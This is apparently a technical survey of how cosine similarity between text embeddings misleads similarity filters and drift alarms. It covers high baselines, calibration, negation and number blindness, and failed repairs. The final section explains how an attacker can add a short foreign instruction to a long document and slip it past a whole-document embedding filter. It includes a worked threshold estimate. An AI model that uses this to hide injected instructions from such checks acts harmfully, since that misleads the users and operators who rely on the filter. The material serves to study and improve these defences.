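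Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Some encoders expect a short instruction before each text. For one large E5 model, the mean vector had a length of 0.849 with no instruction and 0.926 with an instruction to classify the text, which raises the baseline from 0.72 to 0.86. Language mattered much less. A mean computed from ten languages was almost the same length as the English one and pointed only 13 degrees away from it.

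### When the ranking suffers too

The model assumes that every text has the same shared component. If c differs between texts, the formula becomes

cos(u, v) = √(c₁c₂) + √((1−c₁)(1−c₂)) · s

Suppose the reference text has c = 0.6. One incoming text has c = 0.8 and is weakly related to the reference, with s = 0.2. Another has c = 0.4 and is more closely related, with s = 0.4. The first scores 0.75 and the second 0.69, so the less related text ranks higher. If both incoming texts had c = 0.6, they would score 0.68 and 0.76.

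Scores depend on properties other than meaning. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues fitted a regression to 2,710 comparisons between word uses that had the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the expected cosine by about 0.01, so a word a thousand times more common than another would score about 0.10 lower. The effect may be smaller for whole texts. Kisung You's *Semantics at an Angle* (2025) describes another problem, called hubness, in which some vectors in high-dimensional spaces are close to an unusually large number of others. A text with such a vector can score well against many unrelated references.

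The most serious departure occurs when a few coordinates are very large and also vary from text to text. Take a reference vector (10, 1, 2, 3) and two candidates:

| Candidate | Cosine with the reference | Correlation of the rank orders |
|---|---|---|
| P = (10, 3, 2, 1) | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Q = (4, 1, 2, 3) | 0.92 | 1 |

Q matches the reference on every coordinate except the first, and P matches on only two of the four, but P has the higher cosine similarity because the first coordinate dominates the dot product. A rank-based measure scores Q higher because it replaces each number with its position in the order from smallest to largest, so 10 becomes "the largest".

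Parupudi tested how often this matters, with 19 measures of similarity on seven sets of sentence pairs. The encoders fell into two groups, depending on whether a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. (In GPT-2, one coordinate holds 41%.)

| Encoders | Rank correlation of cosine with human labels | Gain from the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with well-spread variance | 0.602 | 0.001 |
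| 9 with concentrated variance | 0.324 | 0.055 |

In the second group, the rank-based measure alone provided nearly all of the gain, improving on the cosine by 0.053. To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the ten strongest from each encoder's vectors. The cosine's correlation in the second group rose to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over the cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This is strong evidence about the cause but not proof, because the dominant directions may also hold other information.

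Parupudi calls this concentration of variance anisotropy, but a high baseline can occur without it. Variance measures how vectors differ from their average, so a component that every text shares adds nothing to the variance. E5-large has a baseline of 0.70, but its largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine ranks its pairs as well as any other simple measure.

This is reassuring for most filters, because the encoders that developers usually choose for similarity are in the first group. But training on cosine does not guarantee that an encoder will be in that group, since E5-Mistral was trained this way and is in the second. A developer with an encoder from the second group would usually do better to replace the encoder than the measure, because changing the measure gains 0.055 and still leaves the encoder far behind the first group.

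Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, reports a more general advantage for a measure based on order. The measure divides the dot product of two vectors by the largest value that product could reach if the numbers in both vectors were sorted. Ai found that it consistently matched human judgments better than cosine did across 11 embedding models, including general-purpose ones. Both findings can be true if the improvement on well-spread encoders is consistent but tiny.

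### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

All of this assumes that the angles between an encoder's vectors are meaningful. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that for some models they need not be. The paper's argument concerns recommender systems like the one Netflix uses to suggest films. Such a system learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two. Developers often then use the cosine between two film vectors to measure how similar the films are.

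Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 2). The predictions are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. The dot product of the film vectors is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0.

If we now multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide that of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (1, 2). The predictions are still 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. But the dot product of the films is now 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. Dividing the films' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 would instead give −0.8. All three versions make the same predictions, so we cannot tell from the data which cosine is right.

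Whether training leaves this freedom depends on how it penalises large numbers. Steck and colleagues compared two common objectives. The first penalises only the product of the user and film parts of the model, which rescaling does not change, so every version is equally good. The second penalises the user vectors and film vectors separately. In the example, the stretch raises the sum of all squared coordinates from 17 to 25, so the second objective penalises the stretched version more. The second objective gives a unique set of cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those are the best measure of similarity.

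In one case that they solved exactly, a permitted rescaling made the cosine between any two different films zero. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known groups. Different rescalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. Requiring every item vector to have length one during training rules out the stretched vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose length is about 3.16. Dividing them by their length after training does not help, because the cosine remains 0.8.

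Bouhsine's proof that the constraint removes all the freedom has a gap, because stretching one coordinate can cancel shrinking another. Scaled to length one, the two films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length one but a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. This works only because the two films' coordinates match in size. A third film at (1, 0) would change length, so the constraint would rule out the rescaling. With thousands of items in varied positions, Bouhsine's conclusion almost certainly holds.

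The argument therefore applies little to encoders trained on cosine, which include most encoders used in similarity filters. Their loss is computed from the cosines, so stretching a coordinate changes the loss. When one encoder processes both texts, there is also no second set of vectors that could be rescaled the opposite way to compensate. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine as a remedy. They expect similar problems in deep networks, but their results cover only linear models.

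The warning still applies to vectors from recommender systems and from language models that weren't trained for similarity. It can apply even if the vectors have length one, because a developer may have normalised them only after training. Bouhsine's reply also doesn't establish a fixed meaning for a score of 0.8. E5, for example, was trained on cosine similarity but still gives unrelated texts scores of about 0.7.

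### Information that the cosine misses

Even when training determines the angle between two vectors, their cosine can fail to reflect much of what they have in common. Suppose the third coordinate of a vector records whether a sentence is in the past tense. The cosine between (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) is only 0.1, although the vectors match in tense. The cosine between (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1) is 0.8, although they differ in tense. A classifier can learn to give the third coordinate a large weight, whereas the cosine has no adjustable weights.

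Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, looked for this effect in four language models related to BERT. For each sentence, they took the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosines between the three on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages, then trained simple classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

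How close two vectors were did not predict how similarly they performed. In Electra and DeBERTa, the average vector and the special token's vector were almost perpendicular but did about equally well on the tasks. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together, yet their results differed widely. In a further test on 4,004 English sentences with 14 phrase patterns, a network trained to recognise the patterns from one kind of Electra vector also worked on the others, so the nearly perpendicular vectors held the information in the same form.

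This fits the Singapore result, where a trained classifier on embeddings did better than the plain cosine. But Nastase and Merlo compared different representations of the same sentence, while a filter compares different texts represented in the same way. Their result shows that vectors can share information that the cosine does not reflect. They left out encoders trained for similarity, and the cosine can still be informative for such encoders, whose scores Tacheny found to follow human ratings closely.

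### Centring and whitening

Centring removes the component that all texts share, which causes much of the trouble. It subtracts the mean vector from every embedding and rescales the result to length one. In the shared-direction model, this leaves only a and b, so a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.5 and the baseline of 0.6 becomes 0. The ranking, which was already right, stays the same.

A method closely related to centring removes the part of each embedding that lies along the mean direction, however large that part is. This can also correct a ranking. In the example where c differed between texts, it would restore the scores of 0.2 and 0.4 and put the more relevant text first.

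Ren and colleagues tested this second method on 38 encoders and more than 600 benchmark tasks. Classification improved clearly for 29 encoders and got clearly worse for none. That count overstates how often the method would help in general, because they had deliberately added encoders with long mean vectors, where they expected it to help. The gains were also small. In a separate comparison of five encoders, the average score rose by at most 0.69 percentage points, and it fell by 0.05 for all-MiniLM, which has almost no shared component to remove. Such benchmarks mostly do not depend on a fixed cosine threshold, so their scores reflect little of the benefit of lowering the baseline, which may be the more useful effect for a filter.

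The mean has to come from texts prepared in the same way as the texts being screened. For the large E5 model, the mean with the classification instruction pointed about 30 degrees away from the mean without it. If a developer embedded texts with the instruction but removed the direction of the mean computed without it, the baseline would still be roughly 0.6.

Whitening centres the vectors, then rescales them along each direction so that all directions have the same variance. Suppose texts typically differ by 0.3 along one direction and by 0.01 along another. After whitening, a difference of 0.01 in the second counts as much as a difference of 0.3 in the first. If the second direction holds mostly noise, that noise now affects the similarity score as much as the signal does.

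In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the method made all five encoders worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points. The E5 model lost the most, although it had the highest baseline and so might have been expected to benefit most. Parupudi saw a milder version of this problem when removing the ten strongest directions from well-spread encoders lowered the cosine's correlation with human labels by 0.014. Some strong directions carry meaning, so a method that treats them all as defects loses information.

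### Calibration, and what it cannot repair

Calibration leaves the vectors alone and translates the score. Tacheny took 5,749 other pairs from the STS Benchmark and, for each encoder, fitted an increasing function from the cosine to the human rating. The simplest was an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

g(cos) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·cos + b))

The parameter a sets how far the curve stretches the encoder's band of scores, and b sets where the middle of the band falls. Two more flexible functions gave similar results. On the test pairs, calibration reduced the average gap between score and human rating from as much as 0.36 to between 0.01 and 0.04 for every encoder. With a threshold of 0.8 on the new scale, people had rated 79% to 86% of the accepted pairs as similar, depending on the encoder, compared with 29% to 73% before calibration.

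For e5-base, the share rose from 30% to about 85% because a calibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine much higher than 0.8. The encoders had not improved, and a developer could have made the same decisions by raising the original threshold. A higher threshold can only reduce the share of similar pairs that the filter accepts, which had been close to 100%.

The new scale also depends on what the raters were asked. Tacheny applied the fitted functions to two other collections, in which people had rated how related two sentences are. The calibrated scores were too low. For all-mpnet, calibration widened the average gap between scores and ratings from 0.04 to 0.11 on one collection and from 0.05 to 0.14 on the other. The sentences differed as well as the instructions, so the cause is uncertain, but sentences can be related without being similar. A bank that wants a score of 0.8 to mean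 "on topic for our mortgage chatbot" would have to collect ratings of how on-topic texts are for that chatbot.

Calibrating scores with an increasing function cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example of ten scores, an unwanted text scored 0.72 and a harmless one 0.70. If calibration turns 0.72 into 0.35, it must turn 0.70 into 0.35 or less. Any threshold that passes the harmless text therefore still passes the unwanted one, and the AUROC stays at 0.75. For the same reason, calibration would not have helped the Raspberry Pi assistant detect its trick questions.

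A function that sometimes decreases could reverse the order of the two texts, but it would still give the same result for any two texts with the same cosine. Separating such texts requires other information, such as a different encoder, a classifier that uses the full vectors, or a model that processes both texts together. Another encoder may at least make different mistakes. When Tacheny compared the six encoders two at a time, they disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of cases.

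Setting a separate threshold for each reference can also help. Tacheny describes a cache, vCache, that learns a threshold for each stored question because no single threshold could guarantee correct answers. If unrelated questions score 0.5 against one stored question and 0.7 against another, separate thresholds can allow for the difference, but they cannot change how new questions rank against the same stored question.

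### Choosing the number

BGE's developers advise choosing a threshold from the distribution of scores on one's own data, and suggest values such as 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9. These are much stricter than many thresholds Frias found in published software, but they suit an encoder with a high baseline.

A developer can follow this advice by scoring a few thousand texts that the filter should reject against the real reference text. The threshold depends on both the average of these scores and how widely they vary. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of 0.77 would then let through about 1% of the unwanted texts. For another encoder with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the equivalent threshold would be about 0.21. The developer then scores texts that the filter should pass and checks how many the same threshold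 would block. If it blocks too many, the two sets of scores overlap, and lowering the threshold to pass more of the wanted texts would also let through more unwanted ones.

A filter that rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1 has to use fixed limits, measured once on a large sample. A user in another Hugging Face discussion, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, instead set the lowest score in the batch to 0 and the highest to 1. For the word "cat", this gave 0.20 for "mouse", 0.09 for "house" and 0 for "clock", which looked more sensible than the raw scores. But in a filter, the best text in every batch would then score 1 and pass, even if the whole batch was irrelevant.

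The developer has to repeat the measurement whenever the encoder, its version, the instruction placed before the text or the reference text changes. The measured error rate holds only for texts like those in the sample. A threshold that stops 99% of random off-topic messages may stop far fewer from someone who knows the topic and writes to match it.

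## Same wording and same meaning

In Frias's audit, one test instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". An altered version began "Administer the study drug". The two had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The production drift alarm under test accepts anything above 0.60, so it treated them as the same instruction. Such a pair is called a collision, because the two texts have different meanings but their embeddings are close enough for a filter to treat them as a match.

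Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can change nearly all of them. Lexical overlap is the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number they use between them. "Close the valve before you refill the tank" and the same sentence with "open" in place of "close" share six of eight words, an overlap of 0.75. "Shut off the flow first, then top up the reservoir" means much the same as the original but shares only "the" with it, one word of 15, an overlap of 0.07. In Frias's test texts, overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for complete rewrites.

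In a crude model, a text's embedding is the average of its words' vectors, and different words have perpendicular vectors. Replacing any one word in ten then gives a cosine of 0.9, and a rewrite that keeps only one word in ten scores 0.1. Real encoders score the rewrite much higher, because training has moved the vector for "close" towards the one for "shut off". But "open" and "close" both occur in sentences about valves, so training that matches texts by subject also moves their vectors together, and replacing one with the other can score well above 0.9 even though it reverses the meaning.

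### The changes that the alarm approved

Frias tested the alarm on 56 altered instructions whose meaning had changed, and it caught none of them. Their scores ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, well above the limit of 0.60. All 15 faithful rewrites also passed, with scores between 0.869 and 0.993.

A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58, even with the threshold tuned on the test data, and calibration would not help either.

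The 56 changes came from two collections, one from Frias's own project and one written in a separate session without access to the project's texts or code. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of change. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a faithful rewrite scores above an altered instruction.

| Change | Project's own collection | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
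| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The 0.000 means that every weakened obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The alarm did only slightly worse than guessing on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings. It did worst on changes that are easy to overlook and can do serious harm, such as a required safety check that becomes a recommendation or a dose that goes from 5 to 50 milligrams.

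Other researchers have also found that embeddings handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The correct answer scored higher 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. Results also varied with the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

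That test is harder than detecting drift, because the encoder has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, while a drift alarm only has to register that the number changed. Frias's results on quantities suggest that the audited encoder does badly even at registering a change.

Frias also tested two of the published components from the survey at their default settings. Depending on the encoder, LlamaIndex's answer checker accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, and LangChain's redundancy filter dropped one of two documents that disagreed, as a duplicate, 20% to 90% of the time. The four software test suites that Frias read contained no pair of texts with the same wording and opposite decisions, so a developer who ran them would not have seen the problem.

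### Testing wording and meaning separately

If reversals nearly always share more words with the original than faithful rewrites do, a low AUROC could have two causes. The encoder may hold no information about whether the texts agree, or it may hold some that the effect of shared words outweighs. To separate these, Frias wrote four variants of each original text, crossing agreement with overlap. For the valve instruction, they could look like this:

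| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | "Close the valve before you fill the tank again." | "Shut off the flow first, then top up the reservoir." |
| Disagrees | "Open the valve before you refill the tank." | "Let the liquid run while topping up the reservoir." |

The two tasks were to judge whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a rewrite preserves a constraint. Each task had ten original texts, for 80 pairs in all. Frias scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven encoders, including the one in the production alarm.

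The cosine almost perfectly separated pairs with many shared words from pairs with few, with an AUROC of at least 0.975 for every configuration. When word overlap was held constant, the AUROC for separating agreement from disagreement ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other. It shortens its vectors to 256 numbers, but the full-length vectors scored 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening was not the main cause of the low scores.

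Frias compared complete reversals of meaning with paraphrases that shared just as many words. The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, separated them with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks. This is good evidence that a single vector can hold the difference in meaning. But the test had only ten pairs of each kind, so the 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

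A filter with a fixed threshold still can't use much of that information. Frias tried five thresholds from the survey, from 0.30 to 0.95, on nine configurations and two tasks, which makes 90 combinations. The best balanced accuracy was 0.700, and the median was 0.525, barely better than guessing.

### How an unbalanced test exaggerates the failure

An encoder can rank meaning correctly and still fail as a filter. As a hypothetical example, suppose the score for two texts on the same subject is 0.50, plus 0.40 times their lexical overlap, plus 0.10 if they agree.

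| | Overlap 0.7 | Overlap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Disagrees | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Within each column, the text that agrees always scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. But the natural way to write test cases is to compare one-word reversals, which score 0.78, with free rewrites, which score 0.64. The same encoder then has an AUROC of 0.

Frias reproduced this effect by keeping only the reversals with many shared words and the faithful rewrites with few shared words. The AUROC fell to exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and to 0.040 or less in the rest. The same encoders had scored between 0.440 and 0.815 on the balanced set. A developer who saw only the unbalanced result might conclude that embeddings represent negation backwards.

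Frias nearly published such a conclusion. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 cases, but the reversals also shared far more words with the original. When word overlap was held constant, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias withdrew the earlier conclusion because of a review of the study's main claims by language-model agents.

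The unbalanced comparison is an unfair test of the encoder but a realistic test of the filter. If real rewrites follow the natural pattern, the filter will mostly receive one-word changes and free restatements, and it will misclassify them. The invented example also shows why no single threshold works. The best threshold is about 0.83 in the first column and 0.59 in the second, and any one threshold classifies at most three of the four texts correctly. In Frias's data, the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on overlap, with a median shift of 0.264.

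All of these texts are short software and clinical instructions. One language model generated them under one person's direction, and one annotator labelled them. Only one deployed system went through the full audit. The exact AUROCs may therefore differ on other texts. The alarm failed on all 56 changes, and this is less likely to be chance because even the lowest score was 0.23 above the limit.

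Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, held overlap constant in a simpler way, by inserting one word at a random place in a sentence. The word was either an article such as "the" or the word "not" (or the Dutch equivalents). With GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, and short descriptions of job skills, "not" moved the embedding more than an article did, and the two sets of scores overlapped by only about 2%. With FastText, an older method, the negated sentences stayed closer to the original. The GroNLP result is encouraging, but articles carry so little meaning that the encoder may give them little weight.

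*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives one counterexample, in which a negation scored higher than a near-paraphrase. The original is a long sentence from US federal regulations saying that more funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gave 0.98.

### Why some encoders register a negation

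Training data explains much of the difference between encoders. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and changed about one word in each to make versions with a synonym, an antonym, a typing error, a random word or a negation. It then compared the scores of 60 encoders, adjusting each encoder's scores for its baseline similarity.

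Encoders trained only on questions and answers barely reacted to negation. This makes sense, because "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" are both good matches for the question "Is the bridge open?" Most encoders trained on paraphrases reacted strongly. Their training data included natural language inference (NLI) pairs, which people have labelled by whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, and the contradictions served as non-matches.

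A third group of encoders was trained on every available collection, a total of 1.17 billion pairs. For most of them, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. The pairs also included NLI data, but it made up only 0.24% of the total.

Standard benchmarks don't reveal these differences because their sentence pairs share fewer words. On a common measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100, pairs in the STS Benchmark average 55.8, while the edited Reddit sentences average 92.9. Chiang and colleagues found encoders that treated negation very differently even though their benchmark averages were within 0.2 points of each other. The benchmark score is a poor guide to choosing an encoder for a drift alarm.

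### Can one vector keep track of who did what?

Some researchers argue that the problem lies in the geometry, so no training could remove it. The argument began with CLIP, an encoder that places images and captions in the same space. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) start by requiring that a picture of a car and a dog score higher against "car" and "dog" than against anything else. They show that the vector that best meets this requirement is the sum of the car and dog vectors, scaled to length one.

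A sum of vectors is the same in any order. If the vector for "a red car and a blue dog" is the sum of the vectors for red, car, blue and dog, then "a blue car and a red dog" has the same vector. The sum doesn't record which property belongs to which object, information that researchers call binding. Kang and colleagues conclude that no space of this kind can represent basic content and also handle any one of binding, spatial relations or negation. Ralev and colleagues apply the argument to text, where it implies that every fixed threshold will either accept some small edit that changes the meaning or reject some faithful paraphrase.

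The proof's conditions are stricter than a filter requires. Its condition for negation requires a text and its negation to be less similar than any other pair, so "the bridge is open" would have to be less similar to "the bridge is not open" than to a sentence about boiling rice. A drift alarm only requires the negation to score below a faithful rewrite. The sum is also the vector with the widest total margin, but a correct ranking only requires the right caption to score highest.

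In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) restates the conditions as rankings with a margin and proves that suitable vectors exist. One way to build them is to mark each word's role before adding the word vectors together. For example, "dog" can be (1, 1, 1, 1) and "man" can be (1, −1, 1, −1), with the signs of the last two numbers reversed for whichever word is the object.

| Sentence | Subject + marked object | Sum |
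|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| The man bit the dog | (1, −1, 1, −1) + (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |

The dot product of the two sums is 4 − 4 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Without the marking, both sentences would have the vector (2, 0, 2, 0) and a cosine of 1. A single vector can therefore encode who bit whom.

This method does have a limit. If each phrase combines b parts and the swapped words lie D levels deep in the sentence's structure, Lo shows that

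1 − cosine = 2 / b^D

With two parts per phrase, the cosine between the original and the swapped version is 0 at the first level, 0.5 at the second and 0.75 at the third. In Lo's simulations with vectors of 512 numbers, swaps were reliably detectable only down to the second level. This limit applies to encoders that build sentences this way, and others may do better or worse.

Lo argues that even if suitable vectors exist, encoders fail to find them mainly because doing so barely lowers the training loss. Suppose that in one training example in 1,000, the non-matching caption contains the same words as the correct one in a different arrangement. An encoder that ignores arrangement gives both captions the same score, so its loss on that example is log 2, or 0.69. In the other 999 examples, ignoring arrangement adds almost nothing to the loss. Learning arrangement can therefore lower the average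 loss by only about 0.0007. An encoder that always preferred the wrong arrangement would have only a slightly higher average loss than one that ignored arrangement.

This loosely fits Chiang and colleagues' finding that encoders ignored negation when 0.24% of the training pairs penalised doing so. Lo's result concerns word arrangement in captions, but the same reasoning applies to any distinction that training examples rarely depend on.

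Lo also tested a second possible obstacle, that captions with the same words may have to stay close together for the encoder to be useful. If two captions each have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with a neutral list of their words, their scores for any image can differ by at most 2√(2δ), which is 0.40 for cosines of 0.98. In 18 published encoders, the distance between such captions was only 25% to 35% of the maximum, so this constraint was not what limited them.

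### A negation that is present but too weak

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested whether CLIP's vectors encode negation. For queries such as "no umbrella", CLIP ranked images without umbrellas above images with them in only about 12% of comparisons. When they removed the part of the query's vector that lies along the vector for "an umbrella" and ranked images by the remainder, the figure rose to 68%. The query's vector did encode the negation, but the umbrella part contributed much more to the score.

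Retraining did not fix this. Five versions of CLIP that other groups had trained to handle negation or word arrangement scored between 9% and 19% on a similar test. A much simpler method ranked 89% of the comparisons correctly. It estimates the probability p that the image contains an umbrella and uses 1 − p as the score.

Encoders for sound behave similarly. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. In one of the two models tested, negating a sound moved the embedding only 12% as far as naming a different sound did.

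Handling the negation outside the vector can also help a text search. A query for "migraine treatments other than triptans" contains the word "triptans", so documents about triptans score highly. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, extract the excluded part as a separate query and subtract its similarity from the original score. Suppose a document about triptans scores 0.80 against the full query and one about other drugs scores 0.75. Against "triptans" alone, they score 0.85 and 0.30. Subtracting a fifth of the "triptans" scores leaves 0.63 and 0.69, which puts the document about other drugs first. Across four encoders, the method retrieved fewer excluded documents, but subtracting more also lost more relevant ones. The method needs a query that states what to exclude, so it does not help a drift alarm compare two instructions.

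### Training for negation, and what it costs

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, tried to make embeddings reflect negation more strongly. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. A hedge expresses uncertainty, as in "I will probably go to school". In training, they used the hedged versions as matches for the original sentence and the negated versions as non-matches.

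The effect on individual sentences was large. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards the scores were 0.39 and 0.85. Results on larger tests were more mixed:

| Test | Score from guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that differ by a negation (NevIR) | 25 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
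| Searches that exclude something (ExcluIR) | 50 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| General search | – | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general tests | – | 58.8 | 57.1 |

NevIR gives credit only if the encoder ranks two documents correctly for both of two opposite queries. An encoder that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same document both times and gets no credit, so its score can fall below that of random guessing. The encoder improved considerably but still failed on most of the pairs. Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model that read both documents with the query, scored 74 without any special training.

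The general average fell only slightly, but search performance fell by 17%. Tests on a smaller set of benchmarks suggest that the negated sentences caused this drop. Training on them alone reduced the search score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training on hedged sentences alone gave 48.8. Training on both gave 34.6.

Ralev and colleagues saw similar losses when they trained encoders to reject small edits. Part of the loss may come from their training examples, which paired each sentence with an edited version as the non-match and an exact copy as the match. The encoder therefore learned to push near-copies away but saw no distant paraphrases to pull closer. Such losses matter less for a drift alarm than for a search engine, because an operator can use a separate encoder for each.

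Frias suggests that a better filter could build on this negation and hedging data, but the data could do harm where obligations are concerned. Truong and colleagues' list of hedging words includes "should" and "might", and the training treats a hedged sentence as a match. It therefore does not teach the encoder to score "staff should verify the dose" below a faithful rewrite of "staff must verify the dose".

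### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias used the two collections from the alarm test to evaluate three repairs that a developer might try first. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Repair | Project's own collection | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, one of the strongest encoders | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Adjust the decision for lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a cross-encoder trained on NLI data | 0.831 | 0.533 |

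Switching encoders failed because the test texts followed the natural pattern, in which the effect of shared words outweighed mxbai's greater sensitivity to meaning. The second repair instead gives a small classifier both the cosine and the lexical overlap, so that it can require a higher cosine from texts that share many words. Frias had predicted in writing that the classifier would reach at least 0.70 on the separate collection.

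The filter failed because the relation between word overlap and meaning changed with the author. Faithful rewrites in the first collection had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, so a high overlap was a useful warning sign. In the second collection they ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and some shared more words with the original than a typical altered instruction did. Chance may account for part of the drop in performance, since the collections had only five and ten faithful rewrites. Still, the filter did little better than guessing on the second collection, and a team that tested only on its own texts would have released it without finding this out.

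Another system that Frias examined mapped its embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies, before comparing them. For vectors of length one, the distance in that space always rises as the cosine falls, so the mapping doesn't change any ranking.

Methods that keep the separate token vectors have more information. Ralev and colleagues computed the cosine between every token of one text and every token of the other, then compared ways of turning this grid into a decision. A popular method, MaxSim, takes the best match for each token and averages the results. It improved search but gave near-perfect scores to small edits that changed the meaning. For example, every word of "the dog bit the man" has an almost exact match in "the man bit the dog". A small neural network that also used the positions of the matches rejected such edits much more reliably. However, its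 test pairs came from the same generated collection as its training pairs, so it may do worse on texts from elsewhere, as Frias's second repair did.

Explicit rules can work where the kinds of error are known in advance. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache that uses the cosine only to find candidates, then applies fixed checks based on knowledge of the business data before reusing an answer. Of the 200 test queries, 54 were paraphrases of a stored question. The other 146 included reversals and questions about a different entity. All 146 passed the similarity threshold, while seven of the paraphrases fell below it, so the threshold alone would have had a balanced accuracy of about 0.44. With the checks added, the cache returned no wrong answers and missed only those seven paraphrases. The queries were variations on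 50 handwritten examples, so other users may phrase questions in ways the rules don't cover.

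## How a short insertion disappears in a whole-document vector

Frias's test instructions were only a sentence or two long, so changing one word could reverse the meaning of the whole text. In a longer document, an attacker can leave every original sentence unchanged and add one more. The document still answers the user's question, but it also contains an instruction that the user never gave. A filter that embeds the whole document produces a single vector for all of it, and a short addition barely changes that vector.

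### The averaging model

Treat the document's vector v as a weighted average of two vectors of length one, d for the original text and f for the foreign passage. If the foreign passage has a share w of the average, then

v = (1 − w)d + wf

Suppose the two parts have nothing to do with each other, so that d and f are perpendicular. The dot product of v and d is then 1 − w, and the length of v is √((1 − w)² + w²). Dividing the first by the second gives

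cos(v, d) = (1 − w) / √((1 − w)² + w²)

| Foreign share, w | Cosine with the original | Cosine with the foreign passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| 0.2 | 0.970 | 0.243 |
| 0.3 | 0.919 | 0.394 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

A foreign passage turns the document's vector away from its original direction, but a small turn barely lowers the cosine. When the passage is a small share of the document, halving that share cuts the drop in cosine to a quarter or less.

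A filter usually compares the document with the user's request, not with a clean copy. If the original scores 0.80 against the request and the foreign passage is unrelated to both the request and the original, the new score is 0.80 times the figure in the middle column. A foreign share of 10% lowers the score to 0.795. With a threshold of 0.60, the filter would block the document only once the foreign share reached about 47%.

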